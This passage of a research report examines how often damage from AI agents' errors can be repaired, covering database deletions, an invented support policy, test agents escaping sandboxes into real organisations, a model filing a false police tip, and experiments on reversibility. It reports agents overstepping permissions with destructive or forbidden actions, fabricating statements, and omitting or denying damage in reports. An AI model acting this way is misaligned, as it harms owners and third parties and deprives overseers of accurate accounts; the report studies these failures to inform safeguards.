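Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back. PC Gamer describes the restored copy only as a more recent backup, which would lack anything entered after it was made. The rental firms had also worked for days from the three-month-old version and had presumably entered new bookings, which someone would then have had to merge with the recovered ones.

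### Copies that the agent could not delete

Grigorev's and Crane's agents had the founders' permissions, or more than the founder realised he had granted. Each agent could delete anything its founder could, including the ordinary backups. The copies that survived were the ones the founders could not access either.

Grigorev's and Crane's repairs were slow because each had to persuade a company to act and then wait. Grigorev could not restore a snapshot that his account didn't show, and Crane could not open Railway's offsite store. Lemkin had a restore button and needed no help. Ideally, an owner could restore a copy at any time, but nothing acting in his name could destroy it quickly. Railway's extended 48-hour delay on deletions comes fairly close. Grigorev's new safeguards fall further short, since he admits that anyone with the right commands can switch off his deletion protection. The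 extra step should stop an accident but might not stop a persistent agent.

Some of the success was luck. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two volumes in conflict and deleted the wrong one, which held a live database. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes the same type of request that the PocketOS agent later used, though the thread doesn't mention an agent. When the customer asked whether Railway had a copy from before the deletion, a Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window did not yet cover such requests. Nobody replied further, and Railway's system eventually marked the thread as solved.

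According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up backups, so a copy of this customer's data may well have existed when the employee said it was gone. The employee was also answering a duplicate of the question elsewhere, and the customer might have received better news there. If not, the most obvious difference between the two cases is that Crane's complaint was public and reporters were writing about it. It is also possible that nobody at Railway had thought of using the disaster backups this way until they had to deal with the PocketOS case. Either way, a customer's chance of recovering data after this error seems to have changed a great deal within two weeks, for reasons unrelated to the agents.

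Railway's new safeguards also have gaps. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), a customer who had replaced a database volume on 7 May learned that the 48-hour window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, for which there was "no path forward". docrocket-mad, who had emptied a database on an intact volume, received a similar refusal. To a business owner, deleting, wiping and emptying look like the same accident. Of the four Railway customers, only PocketOS is known to have got its data back from Railway, and only its loss certainly involved an agent.

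Four cases are too few to estimate a repair rate, and the sample is skewed because people post on a support forum when they have a problem they can't fix themselves. But the cases suggest that the PocketOS outcome was better than a typical customer could have expected.

### An outage and an invented policy

Some errors require restoring a service rather than data. In December 2025, customers in one of AWS's regions in mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on cloud services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed this account and blamed an employee's misconfigured access permissions. It called the outage user error, not AI error, and said any other developer tool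 could have caused the same problem.

The two explanations are compatible. The PocketOS agent also had permissions that nobody intended it to have, and a person with the same token could have deleted the same volume. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but its reply does not show that a human engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Little harm followed, because the service came back and most customers could probably wait half a day to see their spending.

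The other case took place in April 2025 at Cursor, whose coding tool PocketOS would use a year later. Cursor was logging some subscribers out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system that signed its emails "Sam" replied that company policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, and others said they were cancelling. About three hours later a Cursor employee wrote there that the answer was wrong. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, said the customer had received a refund and promised to label AI answers in support emails.

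The support system could do little more than send email, but that was enough to cause harm. The correction and refund compensated for the error but could not bring back a subscriber who had already left in annoyance. They were still a fairly complete repair for a wrong statement about a software subscription, and they cost the company little.

### Deletions without a working backup

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared from the server of the production company, Mastiff. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season.

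TV4 disputes the agent's role. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster first said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no agent had acted independently, but noted that most production companies now use AI in their work. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that Lindqvist had not entirely ruled out AI.

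Human error could mean giving an agent too much access, which would make both accounts partly true, or it could mean that somebody deleted the wrong folder. The case should therefore count as evidence of what happens when a backup fails, but only as possible evidence about agents.

There is much less doubt about the damage. The backup did not work, but the raw footage survived, so editors can edit the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's report that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to help redo it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that forensic tools can sometimes recover deleted files, but TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. Viewers will eventually see a season roughly as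 good as the lost one, but Mastiff will have to pay for most of the editing twice.

Individuals usually have less protection than companies. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the contents of a folder to a new one. According to his reconstruction in *I Watched Gemini CLI Hallucinate and Delete My Files* (2025), the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. Each move then renamed a file to the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived. The agent could not find the files and told Gupta that it had lost his data.

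Gupta had been experimenting, so he lost little of value. But no provider had a second copy of the data on his computer, and he had nobody to call. His case differs from Grigorev's almost entirely because Grigorev had AWS to turn to. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked an agent to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, the operating system and personal files. Crane doesn't say whether the user recovered any of them.

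A built-in restore feature may also fail. In *AI Agent deleted all project files in AI Studio after Billing activation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the agent in Google AI Studio removed every file in a project and that the version history did not restore them. This single report is unverified, but it illustrates the risk of relying on a restore feature before testing it. Grigorev had also done this, and his nightly test now addresses that risk.

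### Intrusions and disclosures

People notice a deletion because something stops working, but an agent can read data it should not see without disrupting anything, so the owner may never find out. AI laboratories disclosed several such incidents in 2026. They look very different from the database cases when recovery time is measured from the error.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, a week after the intrusion had ended.

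OpenAI's disclosure of its accident prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. Repair in the oldest cases could therefore start only after about three months.

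In the most serious incident, the model obtained access credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, which was fast compared with the other cases. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's systems.

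Removing the package protected everyone who had not yet downloaded it, but did nothing for the security company. Organisations can stop further access by replacing stolen credentials and closing the way in, but they can't undo the exposure of data that has already been read. The harm was limited because the readers were models in a test whose developer reported the intrusion and offered to help. A criminal holding the same several hundred rows would have no reason to do either.

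Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company responsible, and its first count was too low. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the July review missed a batch of transcripts. A wider search found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in September, about eight months later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. There are probably more incidents that nobody has found.

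OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that another model, built for long tasks, failed during limited internal use in ways that its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. These measures can make the next error less likely or easier to catch, but they don't retract anything an agent has already sent externally.

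The clearest example of a released message is a false tip to the police. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running Claude Haiku 4.5 through an automated test on randomly chosen websites when the model came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in its form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

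Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* explains that the tip had landed in a spam folder and nobody had passed it on to investigators. Anthropic's claim that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact" is therefore a fair description of the result. The police were also fair to call the delay "unacceptable", because for more than two months a detective who opened the spam folder could have started pursuing a witness who did not exist, and nobody could have warned them.

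This was a near miss because the spam filter caught the error. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. A department spokesman said that these were incomplete and that the department did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. In both cases the recipient's ordinary procedures happened to catch the error before anyone tried to repair it. US officials have since required AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents, which should help victims learn of errors sooner, although a company still has to find the error first.

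### The cases compared

Incident registries hold many more cases than these, but few include usable timing data. In the table, "time to notice" is the time from the error until the person or company able to start a repair knew about it.

| Error | Time to notice | Recovery time | Who repaired it | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes Lemkin's database, July 2025 | Found on day nine of the project | Unclear; Replit calls the restore "one-click" | Lemkin, with Replit's rollback | Any changes after the checkpoint |
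| Claude Code deletes the DataTalks.Club platform, February 2026 | Apparently minutes | About 24 hours | AWS, from an internal snapshot | A day of service, perhaps a day's submissions |
| Cursor agent deletes the PocketOS database, April 2026 | Under 10 minutes | About three days | Railway, from an offsite disaster backup | A weekend of normal business for PocketOS and its customers |
| AWS outage linked to Kiro, December 2025 | Unclear | 13 hours | AWS | 13 hours of one service in one region |
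| Cursor's support system invents a policy, April 2025 | About three hours after the customer's post | Correction the same day, then a refund | Cursor's staff | Some subscribers |
| Finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige* disappears, 2026 (agent's role disputed) | Unclear | Months, still under way | Mastiff's editors, from raw footage | Several hundred days of work and the November premiere |
| Gemini CLI overwrites Gupta's files, July 2025 | Soon after the command | No recovery | Nobody | All but one of the files |
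| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July 2026 | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, 7 to 9 for OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI contained the agents | The secrecy of whatever the agents read |
| Claude models enter three organisations, found July 2026 | Up to about three months | Under way when Anthropic reported it | Anthropic with the victims it could reach | The secrecy of credentials and several hundred database rows |
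| Harmful package on PyPI (one of those three incidents) | About an hour for PyPI; longer for Anthropic | About an hour to remove the package | PyPI's automatic security systems | The secrecy of one company's credentials |
| Claude sends the Philadelphia police a false tip, July 2026 | 72 days | About 11 to 12 weeks, until Anthropic told the police | Anthropic, after a spam filter had stopped the tip | Apparently nothing |

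## Counts from deployed agents: how often errors can be undone

The cases above were reported because they were unusual, so they cannot show how often agents make errors that can't be undone. Measuring this requires counting ordinary agent activity, including activity without errors.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. A tool call is one step by an agent, such as reading a file or sending a message. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, and the paper's example is an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop.

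These figures depend on the judgment of Anthropic's model Claude, which classified the calls. The researchers could not read the calls because of privacy constraints, but they checked Claude's results against internal data where they could. They found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved but sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Reversibility is probably harder to judge than human involvement because it often depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, the PocketOS agent's deletion request would have looked the same whether or not Railway kept an offsite copy.

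The sample also leans towards work that is easy to undo. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers usually keep every earlier version of their code, so they can reverse most edits. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than customers, a long coding job with hundreds of file edits counted far more than a short job that ended in one payment. Some calls came from tests with nothing real at stake, and the researchers could not separate these from live use.

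### What 0.8% means over a long task

An agent may make a hundred calls or more in one task. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a 100-call task contains at least one would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So about 55% of such tasks would include an irreversible step. The figure is about 8% for a 10-call task and about 98% for a 500-call task.

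The calls are not independent, though. An agent that answers customers' emails sends something in almost every task, while an agent that tidies code may never do so. If all the irreversible calls occurred in tasks where a fifth of the calls were irreversible, only 4% of 100-call tasks would contain any. If no task contained more than one, 80% would contain one. Both cases average 0.8 irreversible calls per task, so 55% is a reasonable middle estimate but not a measurement. Anthropic cannot determine the true share from this sample because it cannot reliably link separate calls on its public API into whole tasks.

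Long tasks may also get less human oversight. The researchers found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and they suggest that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Irreversible actions are usually not errors. Most of the emails presumably said what the sender wanted. The share of errors that nobody can undo matches the 0.8% share of irreversible calls only if agents err as often on those calls as on others. Agents might err less often on emails because people check them first, or more often because customers' questions vary so much.

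A military agent that helps staff choose targets might read thousands of images and reports for every strike it recommends, so the irreversible share of its calls would be far below 0.8%. The low civilian figure therefore does little to explain why civilian errors look harmless. It is low mostly because much of an agent's work is looking things up and making small changes.

### Tools rather than calls

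Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools available to agents, not the calls agents make. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, which are packages that connect an agent to services such as file storage, databases and payments. In their draft labels, 115 tools (21.5%) belong to R4, the irreversible class. These make up more than half of the 203 tools that change anything.

| Class | Draft label, all 536 tools | Draft label, 150 tools chosen for review | Reviewer's label, 148 of those tools |
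|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 31 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 34 | 65 |

If agents used all these tools equally often, more than a fifth of their calls would be irreversible, compared with one in 125 in Anthropic's sample. Most of the gap probably exists because agents use the irreversible tools less often than the others. Some of it also comes from the labelling, because a tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. A tool that can run any command that changes a database is R4 even if an agent uses it only to correct spelling.

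The figure for calls helps in estimating how much human approval an agent will need. Decisions about what an agent may access should rest on the figure for tools, because a single unused permission can be enough to cause harm. Crane's token for managing web addresses had caused no harm before an agent used it to delete a volume.

Sufi reviewed the draft labels of 148 tools, including all 31 that the draft called restorable (R1), and agreed with about half of the labels (75). After his review, only two of the 148 tools were labeled R1. If Sufi is right, users of these tools can seldom restore the exact earlier state by their own means.

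However, he approved most of his ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed, and some of its suggestions contained mistakes. He is also one of the paper's two authors, so this was not an independent check. The authors state that their counts are not measured rates of irreversible behaviour. The 21.5% is a rough figure that would probably be higher if the reviewer's standard were applied to every tool.

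Waghmare and Sufi also show that a count of single calls can miss disclosures that take two steps, such as reading private data and then fetching a web page whose address contains it. They replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs against a rule that, once the agent has read data, treats any call able to send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule that checked only whether each call read or wrote something would have required it before 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. These were planted attacks on one older model, so the ratio is weak evidence about everyday use, but it gives some reason to suspect that a call-by-call count of disclosures is too low.

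### Errors in real coding sessions

Counting errors shows more directly than counting actions how often errors can be undone. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 logged sessions of developers working with coding agents across 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, then used a second pass to discard claims that the log did not support. In 90.5% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the developer spent extra effort and lost trust in the agent, but the system was not damaged. Another 8.44% involved damage that was mostly local and reversible. Eleven episodes (0.07%) were in the most severe class.

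These counts are probably the best evidence that civilian agent errors are usually mild, and unlike the famous cases, they have a denominator. But they suggest a reason other than backups, because in nine episodes out of ten there was nothing to restore. The agent misread a request or broke a rule about how to do the work, and the developer had to correct it. In the formula for expected loss, *L* was therefore small whatever the value of *r*.

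Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in the logs for only 9.33% of the episodes, and nearly all of those required an explicit correction from the developer. Developers may have fixed many of the rest outside the conversation, by editing the code themselves or throwing it away. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann and colleagues, who found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final saved version. Not all the discarded code was wrong, but developers evidently remove a great deal of agents' work before it affects anyone else.

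The language model's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample, which is too low to count a class with 11 members reliably. The count also includes only errors that a developer noticed and complained about, so it would leave out an agent that exposed a password without the developer noticing. The logs come from developers who were willing to publish their sessions, and probably few of them were working on a live business database.

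The damage also depended on what the agent could reach. Agents in a code editor mostly affected the task they were working on. Agents run from a command line, where they can usually do more, were more likely to break developers' explicit rules, and their damage extended to the wider project and to systems outside it. Even if today's coding assistants rarely cause serious damage, that may change as people give agents more access.

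### What happened when people tried to recover

An agent can have an undo function that doesn't work. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public reports of people using recovery functions in real work with 26 coding tools, 12 research systems and 12 *runtimes*, which are programs that keep an agent running over long periods. The search found 128 reports, none about a research system.

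The run recovered fully in 19 of the 128 reports and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback led to full recovery in 1 of 15 reports. Resuming from a saved checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27, and some users could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand. Activity logs worked better, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and no failed recoveries, because a person could read the log, work out what had gone wrong and repair it.

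In several of the failures, the undo function worked as designed. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost their own unsaved work with it. In another tool, Kilo Code, a revert removed the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

These poor results do not show how often recovery fails. In 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was posts on GitHub's issue tracker, where people report problems and rarely mention a successful undo. Hapuarachchi also recorded one outcome for each combination of product and recovery function, so a rollback that had worked ten thousand times and failed once could be counted as a single failure.

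A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors and people undo 950 of them. If users report 2% of the successful recoveries and 90% of the failed ones, the public record will contain 19 successes and 45 failures, the same split Hapuarachchi found, leaving aside the partial and unclear cases. If users reported successes and failures equally often, that split would mean that people undo only 30% of errors. The reports fit any true rate from 30% to 95%, and the rate could be below 30% only if users were more likely to report successes.

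Hapuarachchi checked what each of 38 coding tools and runtimes offers, so the result doesn't depend on who files reports. None could compensate for effects in outside systems, for example by cancelling an order that the agent had placed. Two could clean up only their own records when a later step failed. The makers rely on approval requests and isolated environments to prevent outside effects, and on restoring local files. Among the 12 research systems, Hapuarachchi found six with a described way to compensate, three of them tested on benchmarks, but no report of anyone using one in real work. Hapuarachchi disclosed co-authoring one of the research systems, and so has some stake in reporting this gap, but other people can check for a missing feature fairly easily.

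If a deployed agent emails the wrong customers, its undo function won't help, and a person has to write the apology, as Cursor's staff did after the invented policy. Letting the agent fix the problem is also risky. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded benchmark runs and found that agents made a harmful recovery attempt after 30 of 143 half-completed actions.

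### What incident registries leave out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public from 2022 to early September 2026. Many concern security weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. In 92, an agent failed without any attacker provoking it, which is the kind of error considered here.

Somebody suffered a real consequence in 87 of those 92 failures. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, by contrast, the great majority of errors led only to lost effort and trust. Agents can hardly be harming people in 95% of their unprovoked failures, so the registry must be missing most of the harmless ones, because a failure that somebody catches in time seldom becomes public.

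Kumar and colleagues considered reversibility as a field, but their sources mentioned it too rarely for them to analyse it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguard worked. The registry therefore cannot show how many of the 87 harmful failures people later repaired. For example, the paper opens with the Replit deletion as a case of "real data loss", without mentioning that Lemkin got his data back with a rollback. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a commercial reason to collect failures, but the information about repairs was missing from the original reports.

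Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two older public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and marked 42 in which the people affected could not get an effective repair. The coders used this label only where the source reports described a failure of repair, so the other 653 include successful repairs, errors that needed none and reports that ended before the outcome was known. Wang and colleagues point out that neither collection records whether the outcome could be undone.

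They also use a broad definition of an agent that includes chatbots and voice assistants. Of the 242 incidents in which the system acted with high autonomy, 20 (about 8%) had no effective repair, compared with 22 of the 453 (about 5%) with low autonomy. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from such differences because the collections reflect what journalists reported. They do say that low-autonomy incidents usually involve a false statement, which someone can in principle correct, while high-autonomy incidents usually involve an action, which may have destroyed whatever a repair would have needed.

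PocketOS is one of their examples of this, although Railway eventually recovered the lost data. Press reports of an agent error tend to appear within hours, but repair may take days, so anyone who classifies an incident from early reports will tend to record it as worse than it turned out to be.

A third collection, from MIT, also lacks data on recovery. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the collection as about 1,500 incidents, each with details of the harmed party, a subject category and 30 severity ratings, but mentions no field for recovery. MIT's team built the collection by adding labels to the AI Incident Database, so it is very unlikely to contain information about repairs that the original reports lacked.

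*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and concludes that the harm is "often permanent". Disclosures of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17% of the cases. The finding does not show that the harm is usually permanent, and the sample may overrepresent permanent losses because people who have recovered their files have less reason to complain. Still, it counts against the idea that civilian agent errors are inherently reversible.

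### The missing count

People undid several of the most famous civilian agent errors, but no count shows that people undid most civilian agent errors. The available counts support a weaker claim, that most civilian errors do little damage to begin with, and they support it mainly for coding. None of these datasets includes a value for *r*, the share of errors that people repair in time.

Selective reporting makes recovery look rarer than it is for some types of error and more common for others. Recovery probably looks too rare for errors that owners notice, such as deletions and bad edits, because a developer who restores a folder in two minutes is unlikely to report it. Companies also have little reason to publicise mistakes they caught internally, and Kumar and colleagues note that safeguards that worked seldom appear in public reports.

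The best-known deletions may be exceptions, because publicity can prompt a provider to restore the data, as it may have done for PocketOS. People who know only these cases will therefore probably overestimate how often providers restore deleted data.

Owners can't report disclosures they never discover, so the bias makes permanent harm from unnoticed errors look rarer than it is. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that show when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once and 10% only later. But every one of these reports exists because somebody eventually noticed, so the true share of late or missed discoveries must be higher. Anthropic found its own agents' intrusions only when it went back through its test records, and a company that uses an agent to answer its email is unlikely to check as thoroughly.

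## Experiments: what makes the damage permanent

To measure how often people could undo an agent's damage, researchers can cause errors on purpose and then try to repair them. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) did this in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* to find out whether the damage depends mainly on the model, the restrictions around the agent or the database system.

Every database held records from the same invented online shop, some of them live data and others *staging* data for tests. Every fiftieth live record was a protected row, marked as under legal hold. A trial counted as a permanent loss if protected rows disappeared or changed beyond what the task required and the system's own undo features could not restore them.

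### Scripted mistakes on four systems

In the first part of the study, a script, not a model, made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting tables, changing every row instead of one, or running a cleanup meant for staging on the live data. The researchers ran the script on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, four widely used systems that store data in tables. The script never varied, so any difference in outcome had to come from the system or its settings.

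The experiments varied the permissions, from each system's defaults to the minimum its vendor recommends for an application, and some runs added a filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands. The experiments also tested every mistake with and without a minimum backup built from the vendor's documented tools.

With default permissions and no backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and system ended in permanent loss, while none did with the backup.

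Only one mistake had different outcomes on different systems. When the script deleted a table inside an unfinished transaction and then cancelled the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB make a table deletion final at once, so cancelling the transaction did not restore it.

The backup result shows that the vendors' instructions work, but the test was easy. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, and nobody added data in between. Waiting ten minutes before the repair made no difference, because none of the four systems had an undo feature that expired. The repair was also incomplete on MySQL and MariaDB, where a new administrator account created by one of the mistakes was still there after the data had come back.

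Permissions were less reliable than backups. The vendors' minimum permissions prevented every scripted deletion of a whole table but only a quarter of mass row deletions, since applications normally need to delete rows. When the staging cleanup ran on live data, only the backup helped. No combination of permissions and filters stopped the cleanup, because the agent was allowed to run each of its commands.

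### Live agents on nine systems

The second part consisted of 9,468 trials in which an agent handled ordinary requests across nine database systems, using six small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt did not mention. One asked the agent to free space on a disk that was 95% full. Another named the five tables the shop's application used and told the agent to remove anything else, which implicitly included a backup copy of the orders.

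The researchers added no backups here, so the only protection was whatever undo each system offers by default. The table covers the four main models with default permissions in about 432 trials per system.

| Database system | Trials with a loss before any undo | Trials with a permanent loss | Trials that permanently lost original records, not just the backup copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
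| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% | about 6% |

Agents destroyed data in Cassandra and ClickHouse about as often as in MySQL or SQLite, but much less of the damage was permanent. Cassandra automatically copies a table before deleting or emptying it, and restoring from the copy reversed the loss in all 62 trials where one existed. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default but has no documented way to restore emptied tables or rows removed with its ordinary delete command. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the systems differ more in what people can undo than in what a mistake destroys.

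These figures are among the few direct measurements of *r*, the share of errors that people repair in time. For data losses in this experiment, *r* was 1 on Cassandra, about 0.75 on ClickHouse and 0 on the other seven systems, with the same models and tasks. In the scripted tests, a simple backup raised *r* from 0 to 1 on all four systems.

The higher loss rates need interpretation because in 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the only protected rows lost were in the backup copy, and the orders themselves survived. Most of these losses came from the tidying task, in which the agent did what the request literally said. A business would notice nothing wrong until it needed the copy, but the loss would make the next error harder to repair.

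Valkey's 11.1% partly reflects how the researchers arranged the data. They put the live records in the database that every connection opens first, so an agent that did not switch to staging erased the live data. On MySQL, they had cleared a log that is on by default. The owner of a real MySQL server with a complete log might recover more.

In this experiment, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database system. Permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials across the four main models, compared with 0% to 15.5% across the nine systems. An owner can therefore reduce losses with either a more careful agent or a database system with better undo.

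The live trials also confirm that restricting an agent doesn't always protect the original records. The vendors' minimum permissions eliminated losses of original records on Valkey, where nearly all the losses came from commands that erase a whole database. On PostgreSQL, where the agents mostly deleted or changed rows, the loss rate stayed at 4.9%.

### How much weight the results can bear

The conclusion about undo rests mainly on two of the nine systems, and the figure for Cassandra comes from an analysis the researchers added after seeing their first results. The live trials had not included a recovery attempt, so the researchers replayed the agents' commands on fresh copies of the databases and tried the undo seconds later. The replay reproduced the original damage in 193 of 194 cases, which suggests the method is sound, although a real owner would rarely react within seconds.

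Three of the seven hypotheses registered in advance met their criteria. The first was the claim about backups, which the design of the test almost guaranteed. The second, that minimum permissions would protect better than the filter, held for one of nine kinds of damage. The third, that attempted damage varies more between database systems than between models, held only under the original way of counting attempts. The hypothesis closest to the main conclusion failed because it concerned the four systems in the scripted tests, none of which can undo a finished mistake by default.

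Repeated trials with the same model and request nearly always ended the same way, so each system's 432 trials amount to only about a dozen independent tests.

All six models were small enough to run on one laptop, and the researchers did not test any commercial agents. A stronger model might well make fewer mistakes, although the three models of different sizes they compared all lost data in 11% to 13% of trials. The results about undo should carry over to stronger models better than the loss rates, because Cassandra copies a table before deleting it no matter which model gives the command.

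The authors develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team sells a commercial database product. They report no commercial ties to the database vendors or model developers in the study, and they published all their trial records. They checked the scoring software against those records, partly with AI models, but report no independent human check.

The experiment also does not cover how the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS databases were deleted. The agents in those incidents acted through a hosting platform or its management tools, while the agents in the experiment sent commands directly to the database.

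### Damage that the agent does not report

The agent caused some damage in 739 of the live trials with the four main models. In at least 149 of these (20%), it left no usable account of what it had done. It wrote no report in 123 trials, almost always because it reached its limit of 15 turns first. In another 26, it missed or denied the damaging change in its report. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers reread only the reports that their software had flagged.

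The 20% share depends on the turn limit, so it is not a general rate. But agents in ordinary use can also stop halfway through a task, and an owner who expects a report may not think to look for damage if no report arrives.

If an agent doesn't report an error, people take longer to notice it, and by then it can be too late to repair. Suppose the owner of a ClickHouse database has eight minutes to restore a deleted table, and restoring it takes three. If the agent reports the deletion promptly, she has five minutes to read the report and decide what to do. If it reports nothing, she may learn of the loss from a customer an hour later, after the window has closed.

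Even if a backup survives indefinitely, the owner has to work out what changed before she can restore it. Kaya and colleagues advise her to compare the database with its earlier state instead of trusting the agent's account, but she can make that comparison only if somebody saved the earlier state.

### Undoing a mistake can erase later work

The scripted backups restored everything partly because nobody else was using the database. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery when someone else is also making changes. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, and another writer sometimes edited it afterward. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and each method's results were the same across all four versions.

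| Way of undoing the agent's edit | Nobody edited the file afterwards | Someone edited a different paragraph | Someone edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Original text returns | Later edit disappears | Later edit disappears |
| Restore the copy only if the file has not changed since the agent's edit | Original text returns | No undo; the file stays as it is | No undo; the file stays as it is |
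| Compare the versions and remove only the agent's edit | Original text returns | Agent's edit disappears; later edit stays | No undo; the file stays as it is |

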